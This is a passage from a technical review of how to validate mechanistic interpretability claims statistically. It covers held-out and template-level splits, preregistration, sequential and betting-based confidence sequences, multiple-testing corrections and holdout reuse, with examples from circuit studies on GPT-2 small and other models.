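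They didn't run the test on circuits, though they suggest using a circuit's fidelity as the score. This would need adapting for IOI, because a network with random weights has no systematic preference for the correct name, so the denominator of the faithfulness formula would be close to zero. A researcher could instead measure how well a circuit reproduces the random network's own outputs. The earlier comparisons with random circuits test whether the chosen edges do better than other edges in the same trained model. Searching randomised networks would test whether the method finds convincing circuits even where training has created no mechanism.

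Méloux and colleagues consider passing such a test "a very low bar". They think the deeper cause of false findings is non-identifiability, and that the risk grows with the size and complexity of the hypothesis space, the set of explanations a method can return. They argue this in general terms and don't measure it, but a simple calculation supports it. If each wrong explanation had one chance in 1,000 of passing every test, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would pass is 18% in a search through 200 wrong explanations and more than 99% in a search through 5,000.

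They suggest that researchers specify the questions an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation they will accept, and how they will measure error. The questions include what the network would do under each intervention, for a stated range of inputs. Once researchers have fixed all three, which explanation has the lowest error is a matter of fact, although several may tie. To break a true tie, researchers must either narrow the set of explanations they accept or add new interventions on which the tied explanations disagree.

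## Validating circuits and their interpretations on held-out data

The most direct protection against selection bias is to test a claim on held-out data, meaning prompts that played no part in shaping it. The term can be misleading, because a researcher may keep prompts out of the search but then use them to choose the circuit's size or to decide between two descriptions of what it does. A three-way split avoids this by using separate prompts for finding the circuit, making these choices, and testing the final claim.

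### Splitting the prompts three ways

1. Divide the prompts into discovery, selection and test data before running any experiment on them.
2. Search for circuits on the discovery data. Any amount of exploration is fine here, including trying different units and guessing what each head does.
3. Score the candidates on the selection data, and use the scores to choose the units, the size, the candidate function and the inputs the claim will cover.
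4. Write down the complete claim, along with the ablation, the metric and the score that will count as a pass.
5. Run the test once and report the result, whatever it is.

The same steps work for a candidate function. Each test item is then a pair of prompts for an interchange intervention, and both prompts must come from the test data.

Splitting the data into two parts is enough if nothing is left to choose after the search. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) looked for the attention heads in GPT-2 small that matter most for copying. Each prompt contains four random words followed by the first three again, and the model has to supply the fourth. Huang divided 200 prompts in half before measuring any head, picked the five heads whose removal hurt copying most on the first half, and measured those five on the second half.

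Removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average. The average drop was 0.03 for random sets of five heads and 0.05 for random sets from the same layers, and none of 1,000 draws of either kind had an average drop as large as the chosen five. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974). So these heads do affect copying on prompts of this kind, and chance selection can't explain the effect.

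### How a search for the smallest circuit uses up held-out data

A common method is to rank edges on one set of prompts, score circuits of several sizes on a "held-out" set, and report the smallest circuit that reaches the target score. This uses the held-out prompts to choose the circuit's size, so they are selection data, and the reported score is the same one used to select the circuit.

In the invented search from the discussion of circuit size, for example, circuits with 5%, 10% and 20% of the edges had true faithfulness scores of 0.83, 0.90 and 0.96, each measured with a standard error of 0.04. With a target of 90%, the reported score is always at least 0.90, because the rule rejects anything lower. On a fresh test set of the same size, the chosen circuit would score below 0.90 about 31% of the time. The rule picks the smallest circuit in only 4% of searches, but when it does, the reported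 score averages 0.92, while the true score is 0.83.

Held-out data also stops being a fair test if it is used to choose other settings. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a method that extracts a circuit from 1,000 prompts and measures its accuracy on 200 others. The method's two settings are the share of nodes to keep for each prompt and the share of prompts in which a node must appear to enter the final circuit. Someone who tried ten combinations of these settings and kept the one that was most accurate on the 200 prompts would need another 200 to measure its accuracy fairly.

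### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the amount by which a claim's score drops on fresh data:

gap = score on the data that shaped the claim − score on fresh data

Suppose a candidate function predicts the model's answer correctly on 92% of 200 selection items and 85% of 400 test items, a gap of 7 percentage points. The scores have standard errors of about 1.9 and 1.8 points, so the gap has a standard error of √(1.9² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.6 points and a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 12 points. Chance in the test sample is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop.

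The score to report for the claim is still 85%, with its margin of 3.5 points. A claim that drops from 99% to 95% is much better supported than one that scores 40% on both sets, even though the second has no gap. The gap is mainly useful for judging the procedure. If a research group's claims usually lose 7 points, readers can reasonably subtract about that much from the score of its next claim that has not yet been tested on held-out data.

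### Leakage between templated prompts

A test set can share no prompts with the discovery data and still contain almost nothing new. For example, a dataset with 15 templates, 8 objects and 10 pairs of names in either order has 2,400 prompts, and each prompt has seven near-duplicates that differ only in the object. If a researcher splits the prompts at random into three equal parts, the chance that a given test prompt has at least one near-duplicate in the discovery data is about 1 − (2/3)^7, or 94%. Every template will almost certainly appear in all three parts. Information about the test prompts therefore reaches the search through their near-duplicates, a problem called leakage.

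The remedy is to split the data by template rather than by prompt. With 15 templates, a researcher could put five in each of the three parts and divide the names and objects in the same way. The averages used for ablation should also come from the discovery prompts alone, since an average over the whole dataset includes some information about the test prompts.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) replicated an earlier analysis of pairs of heads in the IOI circuit, using eight templates whose first clauses differed from all those the researchers had already inspected. They wrote three prompts for each template and tested 24 pairs of heads on every prompt, for 576 measurements. They summarised the results by template and treated the sample size as eight, not 576.

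But those eight templates come from Wang and colleagues' original IOI study, which used them in finding the circuit. They are therefore new data for the analysis of head pairs, but not for the choice of heads. Testing the circuit itself on new data would need wordings that nobody used to find it. Such a test gets harder as a task becomes popular, because every published result on IOI influences the next researcher's guesses.

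### What can be held out

Fresh prompts are the weakest form of held-out data. A researcher can also hold out templates, whole kinds of input, interventions or models.

| What is new in the test | What a failure would count against | What a pass leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts from the same generator | A claim fitted to one sample | Whether it holds for other wordings |
| Templates, names and objects | A claim about the task that holds only for some wordings | Whether it holds when the prompt's structure changes |
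| Input distribution | The candidate function as a general rule | Whether the result depends on one kind of ablation |
| Interventions | A claim that relies on particular replacement values, or misdescribes what a part does | Whether other models work the same way |
| Models | A claim that a whole family of models shares the mechanism | Whether models outside that family do |

The order is only a rough guide to difficulty. The IOI circuit passed on fresh prompts but failed on a new distribution. When both names appeared twice, it gave the correct name a larger advantage than the model did. A different circuit might pass that test but fail if someone replaced averages with values from another prompt.

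Researchers can easily overlook new interventions because in most studies they settle on one ablation early. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that switching the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Their software therefore runs six checks on each circuit instead of reporting one score. For a held-out test, the researcher would use some of these checks to choose the circuit and reserve at least one for testing it.

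Testing on new models is the most demanding form of validation, and few researchers do it. *Position* (2026), which argues that interpretability should study how models develop during training, observes that most circuit analysis covers one model and often one checkpoint. Readers often assume that a circuit found in one model shows how language models in general do the task. A failure on a second model refutes that broader claim, but not the claim about the first model.

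To test a claim on a new model, the researcher also needs a rule for finding the matching parts. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starting points. A dictionary of features learned from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than predicting their average. After McCann rotated the activations with a matrix fitted on one batch of data, the dictionary worked nearly as well as it did on its own model. Without the rotation, a claim about "direction 212 in layer 3" would have failed on another copy just because the same feature can have a different direction there. The rotation fixes this, but it is also fitted to data, so the prompts used to fit it can't be part of the test.

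### The cost in statistical power

Splitting the data makes estimates from each part less precise. With a third of the prompts in the test set, the margin of error is √3 (about 1.7) times as wide as it would be with the full dataset. Suppose the claim is at least 80% agreement with the model, and the true figure is 90%. An exact test at the 5% level would confirm the claim 62% of the time with 50 test prompts, 88% with 100 and about 99% with 200.

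For a templated task, generating 200 prompts takes seconds, so the main limit is the number of templates. If results within a template have a correlation of ρ, then *k* templates carry at most as much information as *k*/ρ independent prompts, however many prompts the researcher writes for each. With a correlation of 0.3, five test templates are worth at most 17 independent prompts, which gives a score near 85% a margin of error of about 17 points. Fifteen templates would reduce the margin to about 10 points. Writing more templates is therefore a much better use of time than generating more prompts from the existing ones.

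Cross-validation helps when the researcher can't get more data. With 15 templates, the researcher could set three aside, run the whole procedure, including the choice of size and candidate function, on the other twelve, and test the result on the three. After five rounds with a different three set aside each time, every template has been used for testing once. If the researcher instead chooses the size once, using all the templates, and repeats only the search in each round, the test templates have influenced that choice.

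Each round may produce a different circuit, so the average of the five scores measures the discovery procedure rather than any one circuit. This is a serious drawback when the goal is to explain a model by a particular set of heads. The researcher can report which edges recur in all five rounds, but the final circuit is found on all 15 templates, so no held-out templates remain to test it. The rounds also share discovery data, so a standard error that treats the five scores as independent will usually be too small.

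### MIB's public and private test sets

The rules of the MIB benchmark separate the data used to find circuits from the data used to test them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark. For IOI, entrants had 10,000 prompts for finding circuits, 10,000 for tuning their methods, and two test sets of 1,000 prompts each. The organisers published one test set to help people improve their methods faster, so it is in effect selection data. Entrants uploaded their circuits, or a score for each component, and the organisers' system tested them on the other set, which stays private.

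The private set rules out the simplest form of overfitting, since nobody can search on prompts they can't see. Its new names and objects also help detect circuits that depend on particular words. But it uses the same kind of counterfactual as the public data, so a circuit that works only for those replacement values will do equally well on both. Entrants see their private scores, so if they submit repeatedly, they can gradually start selecting circuits based on the hidden set.

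Arad and colleagues give only private scores, which makes some results hard to interpret. One method combined integer programming with a filter for unstable edges and matched or beat the standard method on most tasks. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, its distance from the model's behaviour was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the standard method (0 is best). That task has only 110 prompts for training, 50 for tuning and 50 in each test set. The method may have overfitted these few prompts, or it may be poorly suited to the task. Reporting the public score alongside the private one would help distinguish these explanations.

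MIB also has a track for interpretations. Entrants name a variable, such as the carried 1 in addition, and say where the model stores it. The evaluation might run "17+25=" but patch in the supposed carry from "30+47=", where nothing carries. If the entrant is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. For the best-known method, Mueller and colleagues report that Llama-3.1 8B gave the predicted answer in 54% of cases on average across layers, and in 65% at the best layer. The best-layer figure is a maximum over many layers, which inflates it only slightly with thousands of test items but could inflate it by several points with 50, so anyone claiming that the carry is stored in that layer should check it on further prompts.

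### Predict, intervene, validate

A proposal presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 extends held-out testing from prompts to models. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, asks for three kinds of evidence:

1. *Predict.* Derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it before the test data exist, and check it blind on models that played no part in forming it.
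2. *Intervene.* Change the supposed mechanism directly, with controls for other explanations, and see whether larger changes have larger effects.
3. *Validate.* Test the claim outside the original distribution without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried this on a mechanism in Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent network, in which some internal dimensions don't respond to the input. Across 300 newly trained networks, the prediction separated positive from negative cases with an AUROC of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Editing the weights broke the mechanism in all 393 cases. The claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. If those tests were independent, the true success rate is at least 98% with 95% confidence.

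The most informative result may be that 13 of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds, which shows that the procedure can reject hypotheses its own author proposed.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. The method suits claims about a population of networks, and small recurrent networks take little enough compute that researchers can train hundreds of them. Someone who wants to explain a circuit in one large model has no population to sample from. The second and third stages still apply, but for the first they have to use new prompts instead.

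### What happened when researchers registered their predictions

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, the analysis and the criteria for success before seeing the data that will test them. Several interpretability studies from 2026 did this, usually by saving a dated, frozen version of the plan in a public code repository.

Mahale registered the most elaborate of these tests. The plan was to find IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of settings, each taken from published code, and to use a fixed program to turn every circuit into a statement about which layers drive the behaviour and how many components are involved. Mahale predicted that two random combinations would give different statements more than 20% of the time, and wrote two abstracts in advance, one for each outcome. The statements differed 73% of the time. The two most common were that the early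 layers drive the behaviour and that the late layers do.

The registration also made the problems visible. One of the seven discovery methods crashed every time, which cut the planned 18,480 combinations to 15,840. Only 7,561 of those produced a circuit under the registered rules. Mahale logged these losses rather than repairing them without disclosure.

Mahale's registered hypothesis that discovered circuits would be about as unstable as random circuits of the same sizes also failed. Pooled over all sizes, the discovered circuits looked less stable, at 73% disagreement compared with 68% for random circuits. At a fixed size, the discovered circuits had less disagreement, 27% compared with 42%. The pooled comparison was misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component and so always produces the same statement. Registering an analysis keeps a researcher from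 choosing it to suit the result, but doesn't make the analysis a good one. Mahale reported the registered number and the correction side by side, which seems right.

A registered threshold can also lose its meaning if the test behind it changes. McCann set four pass marks for an explanation of a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets. One required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of altering each component. The original prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five trained copies. McCann replaced it, and the correlation rose above 0.9995. But the new predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding, so this version of the test can't fail. McCann acknowledges this and treats only comparisons between separately trained copies as a real test. Those correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. The explanation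 also missed the pass mark for reproducing the model's behaviour, with an error 1.74 times the limit.

Other studies show useful habits:

- *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), on sign errors in mathematics, tested the same claim on five models and froze a plan for each before its held-out run. The layers came from the discovery data and stayed fixed. Later plans used lessons from earlier models to set their pass marks, so the five results are not five tests of one fixed standard.
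- *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. In one group of five, three passed and two failed. The researchers also trained extra models that they have not yet examined, to keep them for a later replication.
- *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) gives each analysis a status: registered, planned after the main results but with a rule written before running it, exploratory, or pilot. A reader can then give each result the weight it deserves.
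- *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), on the geometry of features in Google's Gemma, fixed in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter. Its title announces a reversal, the sort of result that a researcher free to change the analysis might have explained away.

Most of these registrations rest on the researchers' own records. Researchers can put any date on a saved version of a file, so a plan stored by a third party is stronger evidence. A registration also cannot show that nobody ran the experiment privately beforehand, which is a real concern when the model is public and a run takes minutes. New models and newly generated data are harder to examine in advance, which is probably the best argument for Bugaud's rule that researchers should make the prediction before the test data exist.

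### Sampled tests and proofs

A test on sampled prompts can only limit how often a circuit fails. If it passes on 1,000 random prompts, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but failures may still exist. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit never fails within a whole region of inputs. They work with image classifiers, where a region is a set of images and everything within a small distance ε of one of them. A circuit C is robust for a model M if

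‖C(z) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region

where δ is the tolerated error. To check this, they join the full network to a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input. Verification software then determines whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than δ. Their search removes a component only if the software proves that the remaining circuit still meets the condition.

They compared this with an ordinary search that checks the same tolerance on sampled inputs. Each search produced one circuit for each of 100 batches of images.

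| Images | Ordinary circuits that hold across the region | Average size, ordinary | Average size, proven | Average time for a proven circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

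All the proven circuits hold, because the search accepts only circuits that do. They have at most about a quarter more components than circuits from the ordinary search, but they take longer to find. The ordinary search takes less than a second.

The low percentages may make ordinary circuits look worse than they are. A single bad point in the region is enough to fail, so a circuit that counts as not robust could still agree with the model on nearly every image near the originals. A sampled test would be fairer for a claim about typical behaviour, but the proof is much more useful in a safety case, where someone may search for the bad point on purpose.

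Hadad and colleagues also used proofs to check whether a circuit keeps working whichever activations from the region replace the parts outside it. Between 33% and 63% of circuits found by replacing those parts with zeros or averages did. The proof covers a continuous range of replacement values, so it can reveal circuits that work only under one ablation, which testing on fresh prompts can't do.

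Even so, a proof covers only the regions around the chosen images, so it gives no guarantee for a new photograph outside them. A random sample supports a conclusion about the whole distribution it came from. It is best to combine the two, for example by proving robustness around each image in a random test set. The software still can't handle large language models, and text has no direct equivalent of a slightly changed pixel. But if a prompt generator can produce only a few thousand prompts, testing all of them gives the same certainty as a proof.

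### What a held-out test can't settle

More than one explanation can pass the same held-out test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits with quite different edges did equally well on each other's test data. The combined circuits that Rai and colleagues found for two unrelated tasks also scored well on separate held-out prompts for each task, so the scores did not show that two mechanisms were involved.

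A held-out split doesn't reveal a flaw in the experiment that affects every prompt in the same way. Huang found such a flaw in existing code that was supposed to remove a single attention head. The code zeroed part of the attention block's output, but the block has already mixed its heads together by that point, so the code removed a little of every head's contribution. Across the 144 heads, the effects it measured had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the incorrect and correct versions had none of their top five heads in common. Huang caught the mistake by testing whether the intervention changed what it was meant to change.

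*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) uses the term "validation circularity" for a related problem, in which researchers validate a circuit with the same ablation experiments they used to find it. Testing on new prompts only partly solves this, because the claim may also be fitted to the replacement values used in the ablations.

A result can also replicate on held-out data without supporting its interpretation. Huang's five heads passed the held-out test easily, but four of them are in the model's first two layers, where damage might disrupt almost any task. Huang therefore compared the effect of damaging the heads on copying with the effect on simple arithmetic. The difference between the two effects was larger than for random heads, though not convincingly (p = 0.078). It shrank by more than half in a larger run that Huang had committed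 to in advance (p = 0.274). The held-out data confirmed that the heads matter for copying, but the control task left little reason to call them copying heads.

Two explanations can each pass their own tests and still contradict each other. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached conflicting conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. More prompts of the kind each team was already using would probably have made both teams more confident. Settling such a dispute requires a test for which the two explanations predict different results, chosen before anyone has run it.

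## Testing repeatedly and revising the claim along the way

A held-out set becomes a less reliable test when researchers use its results to revise the claim. The invented IOI explanation was right in 74 of 100 tests, and each revision changed six results, each as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. If the researcher reruns the same 100 tests after each revision and keeps only the revisions that raise the score, each attempt adds 0.94 points on average. After ten attempts the score is about 83%, although the explanation is no better than before.

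In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) produced this effect with random data. They gave 20,000 items random labels and 10,000 random attributes each, and held out half of the items. They then chose 500 attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both halves and combined them into a classifier. Any classifier's true accuracy on random labels is 50%, but this one scored over 63% on both halves because they had already used the held-out half to choose the attributes.

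Results can influence a test in three ways, and each needs its own remedy.

| What the researcher does | What goes wrong | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watches the score and stops when it looks good | The claim gets many chances to pass | Intervals that are valid at every stopping point |
| Draws more tests where the claim seems to fail | The average describes harder tests than the claim does | Weights that undo the oversampling |
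| Changes the claim | The same data suggest the new claim and judge it | A correction that counts every claim, or fresh data |

### Stopping when the result looks good

An extreme stopping rule illustrates the first problem. A researcher runs tests until the first success, then reports the success rate so far. If the true rate is 50%, the reported rate averages 69%, by a formula in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019). The paper proves that the average score is biased upwards whenever higher scores make the researcher stop sooner.

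Realistic stopping rules can also produce many false positives. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated studies with no real effect, checking for p < 0.05 at 100 points as the sample grew from 10 to 1,000 pupils per group. In 37.6% of these studies, at least one check found a "significant" effect. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that the rate can reach 100% if the sample size has no limit. Readers can rarely detect repeated checking from the data alone, so they need to know how the researcher decided when to stop.

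### Stating the claim as an average

*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, by Amir Asiaee, adapts statistical methods for this problem to circuits and other explanations that researchers test by intervening on a model. The first step is to write the claim as an average:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

Here D is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. In an interchange test, Y could be 1 if the explanation predicts the network's answer and 0 otherwise. In a patching test, Y could be the share of the normal logit difference that the patch restores, clipped to between 0 and 1.

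Changing either distribution changes the claim. An explanation may hold when the test swaps each unit with a probability of 0.1 but fail when the probability is 0.5. A report that gives only "fidelity: 0.95" omits which probability the researcher used.

If the researcher fixes the number of tests *n* in advance, the Hoeffding margin introduced earlier gives a single claim a confidence interval with a half-width of √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)), where δ is the accepted risk of error. At 95% confidence, a half-width of 0.05 requires 738 tests. This guarantee holds only if the researcher looks at the result once, after test 738.

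A researcher who wants to check the result after every test needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The simplest version divides the accepted risk of error, δ = 0.05, among the possible stopping points. It assigns test *n* the share δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. The half-width after *n* tests is then √(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)).

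*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) derives narrower sequences. The last row below applies the paper's simplest formula to scores between 0 and 1.

| Method (95% confidence) | Half-width at 100 tests | At 738 tests | At 4,172 tests | Tests needed for 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed number of tests | 0.14 | 0.050 | 0.021 | 738 |
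| Simple Hoeffding sequence | 0.26 | 0.109 | 0.050 | 4,172 |
| Howard and colleagues' formula | 0.20 | 0.076 | 0.032 | 1,717 |

Being able to stop at any time therefore requires 5.7 times as many tests with the simple sequence, but only 2.3 times as many with the better formula.

### Betting against possible scores

All three methods in the table make their intervals wide enough for scores that vary as much as possible between 0 and 1. A good explanation gets nearly the same score on every test, so its intervals are much wider than they need to be. Betting sequences give narrower intervals when scores vary little.

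The researcher plays a betting game against each possible value *m* of the true average, starting with 1 unit of money. Before test *t*, the researcher chooses a stake λₜ using only earlier results. After *n* tests, the money has grown or shrunk to

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

If *m* is the true average, every bet is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore rule out every *m* for which the money has reached 20 units. The remaining values form a 95% confidence sequence.

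For example, an explanation that is right every time scores 1 on each test. With a stake of one half against *m* = 0.90, each test multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05. The money passes 20 after 62 tests, which rules out an average of 0.90. Asiaee starts with a stake of zero, adjusts it after each test and caps it at one half. In his experiment, it took 64 tests to certify that a perfect explanation scores at least 0.90, compared with 889 using the simple Hoeffding sequence.

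### Results for an image classifier and GPT-2 small

Asiaee first tested simplified versions of a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each version kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Four methods produced these versions. They removed units at random, removed the units whose activity varied least ("variance-based"), set units to zero ("hard pruning"), or replaced removed units with combinations of the others ("soft"). The tests then swapped some of the remaining units' activations between two images.

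With a swap probability of 0.5, the best version had a fidelity of 0.69, well below 0.90, but several passed when the probability was 0.1. The second experiment restored sets of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The table shows how many tests each method needed to certify a score.

| Explanation | Estimated score | Certified score | Simple Hoeffding sequence | Betting sequence |
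| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, variance-based, 256 units | 0.990 | 0.90 | 1,141 | 64 |
| | | 0.95 | 6,888 | 252 |
| MNIST, soft, 256 units | 0.984 | 0.90 | 1,219 | 93 |
| | | 0.95 | 9,849 | 342 |
| MNIST, soft, 64 units | 0.929 | 0.90 | over 10,000 | 1,813 |
| GPT-2 small, 13 heads | 0.972 | 0.90 | 1,875 | 102 |
| | | 0.95 | over 2,000 | 357 |
| GPT-2 small, 3 heads | 0.964 | 0.90 | over 2,000 | 110 |
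| | | 0.95 | over 2,000 | 840 |

Asiaee puts the overall saving from betting at 10 to 30 times. The narrower intervals can also settle comparisons. With 256 units and a swap probability of 0.5, soft replacement and random pruning differed by 3.3 percentage points. The margin was 6.7 points with Hoeffding and 1.6 with betting, so the difference was detectable only with betting.

To check the guarantee, Asiaee looked at the results after every ten tests and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. Over 500 runs, the 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

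The guarantee covers only the score that the researcher chose. The GPT-2 experiment patched normal activations into a run on a corrupted prompt, and a circuit that lacks necessary connections can still score high under this direction of patching. Scores were also cut off at 1, so a circuit that restores 150% of the logit difference on every prompt would get a perfect 1.00. Asiaee acknowledges that his method measures a score reliably but can't show that the score captures the right mechanism.

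### Claims close to the threshold

Certification gets expensive when the true score is close to the threshold. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, derive a lower limit on the cost. For yes-or-no tests with a true success rate of τ + Δ and a threshold of τ, any method that is sure to certify the claim eventually, with an error risk of α, needs on average at least about

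2τ(1 − τ) ln(1/α) / Δ²

tests, if Δ is small. With a threshold of 90% and a 5% risk, the exact version of the limit is about 180 tests for a true rate of 95% and about 21,000 for a true rate of 90.5%.

They also measured what happens when researchers skip the interval and only compare an estimate with the threshold. Each claim was that some small set of heads carries the answer on more than a given share of prompts. When the true share was half a percentage point below the threshold, estimates from 100 prompts supported the false claim 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts supported it 16% of the time.

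### Steering the tests toward failures

A researcher who notices failures will want to test more cases like them. The circuit from the discussion of strata scores 0.98 on 90% of inputs and 0.20 on the difficult 10%, so its true average is 0.902. If the researcher draws 37% of the tests from the difficult inputs, the plain average falls to 0.69.

Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each score by the test's probability under the original distribution, divided by its probability under the sampling actually used. Here the common inputs get a weight of 0.90/0.63 = 1.43 and the difficult ones 0.10/0.37 = 0.27. The weighted average is 0.63 × 1.43 × 0.98 + 0.37 × 0.27 × 0.20 = 0.902, the correct value.

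Weights can become enormous if the researcher almost stops sampling some inputs. Asiaee prevents this by mixing the two distributions:

q = (1 − a)Π + a × (a distribution aimed at failures)

No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − a). In the example, *a* = 0.3 and the second distribution puts all its probability on the difficult inputs. The researcher may revise the second distribution after every test, but only before seeing the next score.

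In practice, steering sampling toward likely failures didn't reduce the number of tests needed. Asiaee compared ordinary random sampling with a fixed distribution weighted toward likely failures and one adjusted based on earlier failures, using five runs of each.

| Task | Random sampling | Fixed steering | Learned steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show that a poor explanation scores below 0.70 | 88 | 201 | 118 |
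| Certify that a borderline one scores at least 0.90 | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

These are median numbers of tests. The paper concludes that steering is more useful for finding failures than for certifying good explanations. On the first task, learned steering beat random sampling in three of the five matched runs but had a higher median, so the evidence for a benefit is weak.

Weighting also requires known sampling probabilities, which a researcher who picks prompts by intuition doesn't have. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that searching this way can't support a claim about average performance. The researcher can still claim that a failing group exists if they name a sufficiently large group before each test and draw prompts from it at random.

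One of their methods also uses betting. To test whether every large group scores at least 80%, the researcher could bet on a success rate of 50%. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each success by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Four failures in five tests multiply it by about 24, which is enough to reject the claim at the 5% level. But if the search finds nothing, the circuit may still have a failing group that a better search would find.

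### Correcting for several claims

Everything so far assumes that the claim stays the same. If the researcher tests several claims and lists them in advance, a correction for multiple testing is enough. With the Bonferroni correction, the researcher tests each of *m* claims at level α/*m*, which keeps the chance of any false confirmation at or below α, regardless of how the tests depend on each other.

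This can be too strict for a scan of thousands of edges, where a few mistakes may be acceptable. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) defines as

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

where R is the number of confirmed claims and V the number of those that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times α/*m*. It then confirms that claim and every claim above it on the list.

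For example, ten edges might have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030, 0.034, 0.041, 0.047, 0.052 and 0.055. Without a correction, eight pass at the 5% level. With Bonferroni, which requires p ≤ 0.005, two pass. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the kth smallest p-value with k × 0.005. Four edges pass under this rule, because the fourth p-value is below its limit of 0.020 and every later one is above its limit.

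Benjamini–Hochberg can fail if the tests depend on each other in certain ways, and tests of edges that share prompts are unlikely to be independent. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026), a study of biological neurons, uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which works under any dependence. This version divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. In the example, that leaves one confirmed edge. For all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, it would make the limits about 11 times as strict.

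Betting is another way to handle dependence between tests. He and colleagues registered 224 claims about heads in seven language models, tested 223 of them live and certified 220. They used a false-discovery procedure that is based on the money won and is valid under any dependence. It limited the expected share of false claims among the 220 to 5.1%.

### Reusing a held-out set safely

These corrections don't work if each new claim depends on how the last one did. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for this situation. The researcher can explore the training data freely but can reach the held-out data only through a program:

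1. The researcher submits a claim, and the program calculates its average score on both datasets.
2. The program compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold plus random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, the program returns the training score.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out score with some noise added, redraws part of the threshold's noise and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
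5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

With a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout would usually return 0.84 for a claim that scores 0.84 in training and 0.83 on the held-out data, so the researcher would learn only that the two scores are close. For a claim that scores 0.92 in training and 0.83 on the held-out data, it would return a value near 0.83 and use up one unit of the budget. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

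The formal guarantee requires a huge amount of data. Under Dwork and colleagues' theorem, testing ten claims with a budget of three, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence requires about 12 million held-out items. Using ten fresh sets instead, with the same margin and overall confidence, requires about 12,000 items in total. The researchers say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used less noise than the proof requires.

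Reusing test data becomes more attractive as the number of questions grows. A fresh test set for each question requires data in proportion to the number of questions, while *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes an efficient method for reusing data that needs an amount proportional to the square root of that number. A circuit researcher who revises a claim only a few times and can generate new prompts, however, is better off using fresh data.

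Fresh data removes the bias from each score, but a researcher who keeps trying will eventually confirm something false by luck. He and colleagues handle this by giving each new candidate a share of the error budget when the researcher proposes it, and counting only the tests that come afterwards. Shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, or 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)) for candidate *j*, never add up to more than 1, so the researcher doesn't need to know in advance how many candidates there will be.

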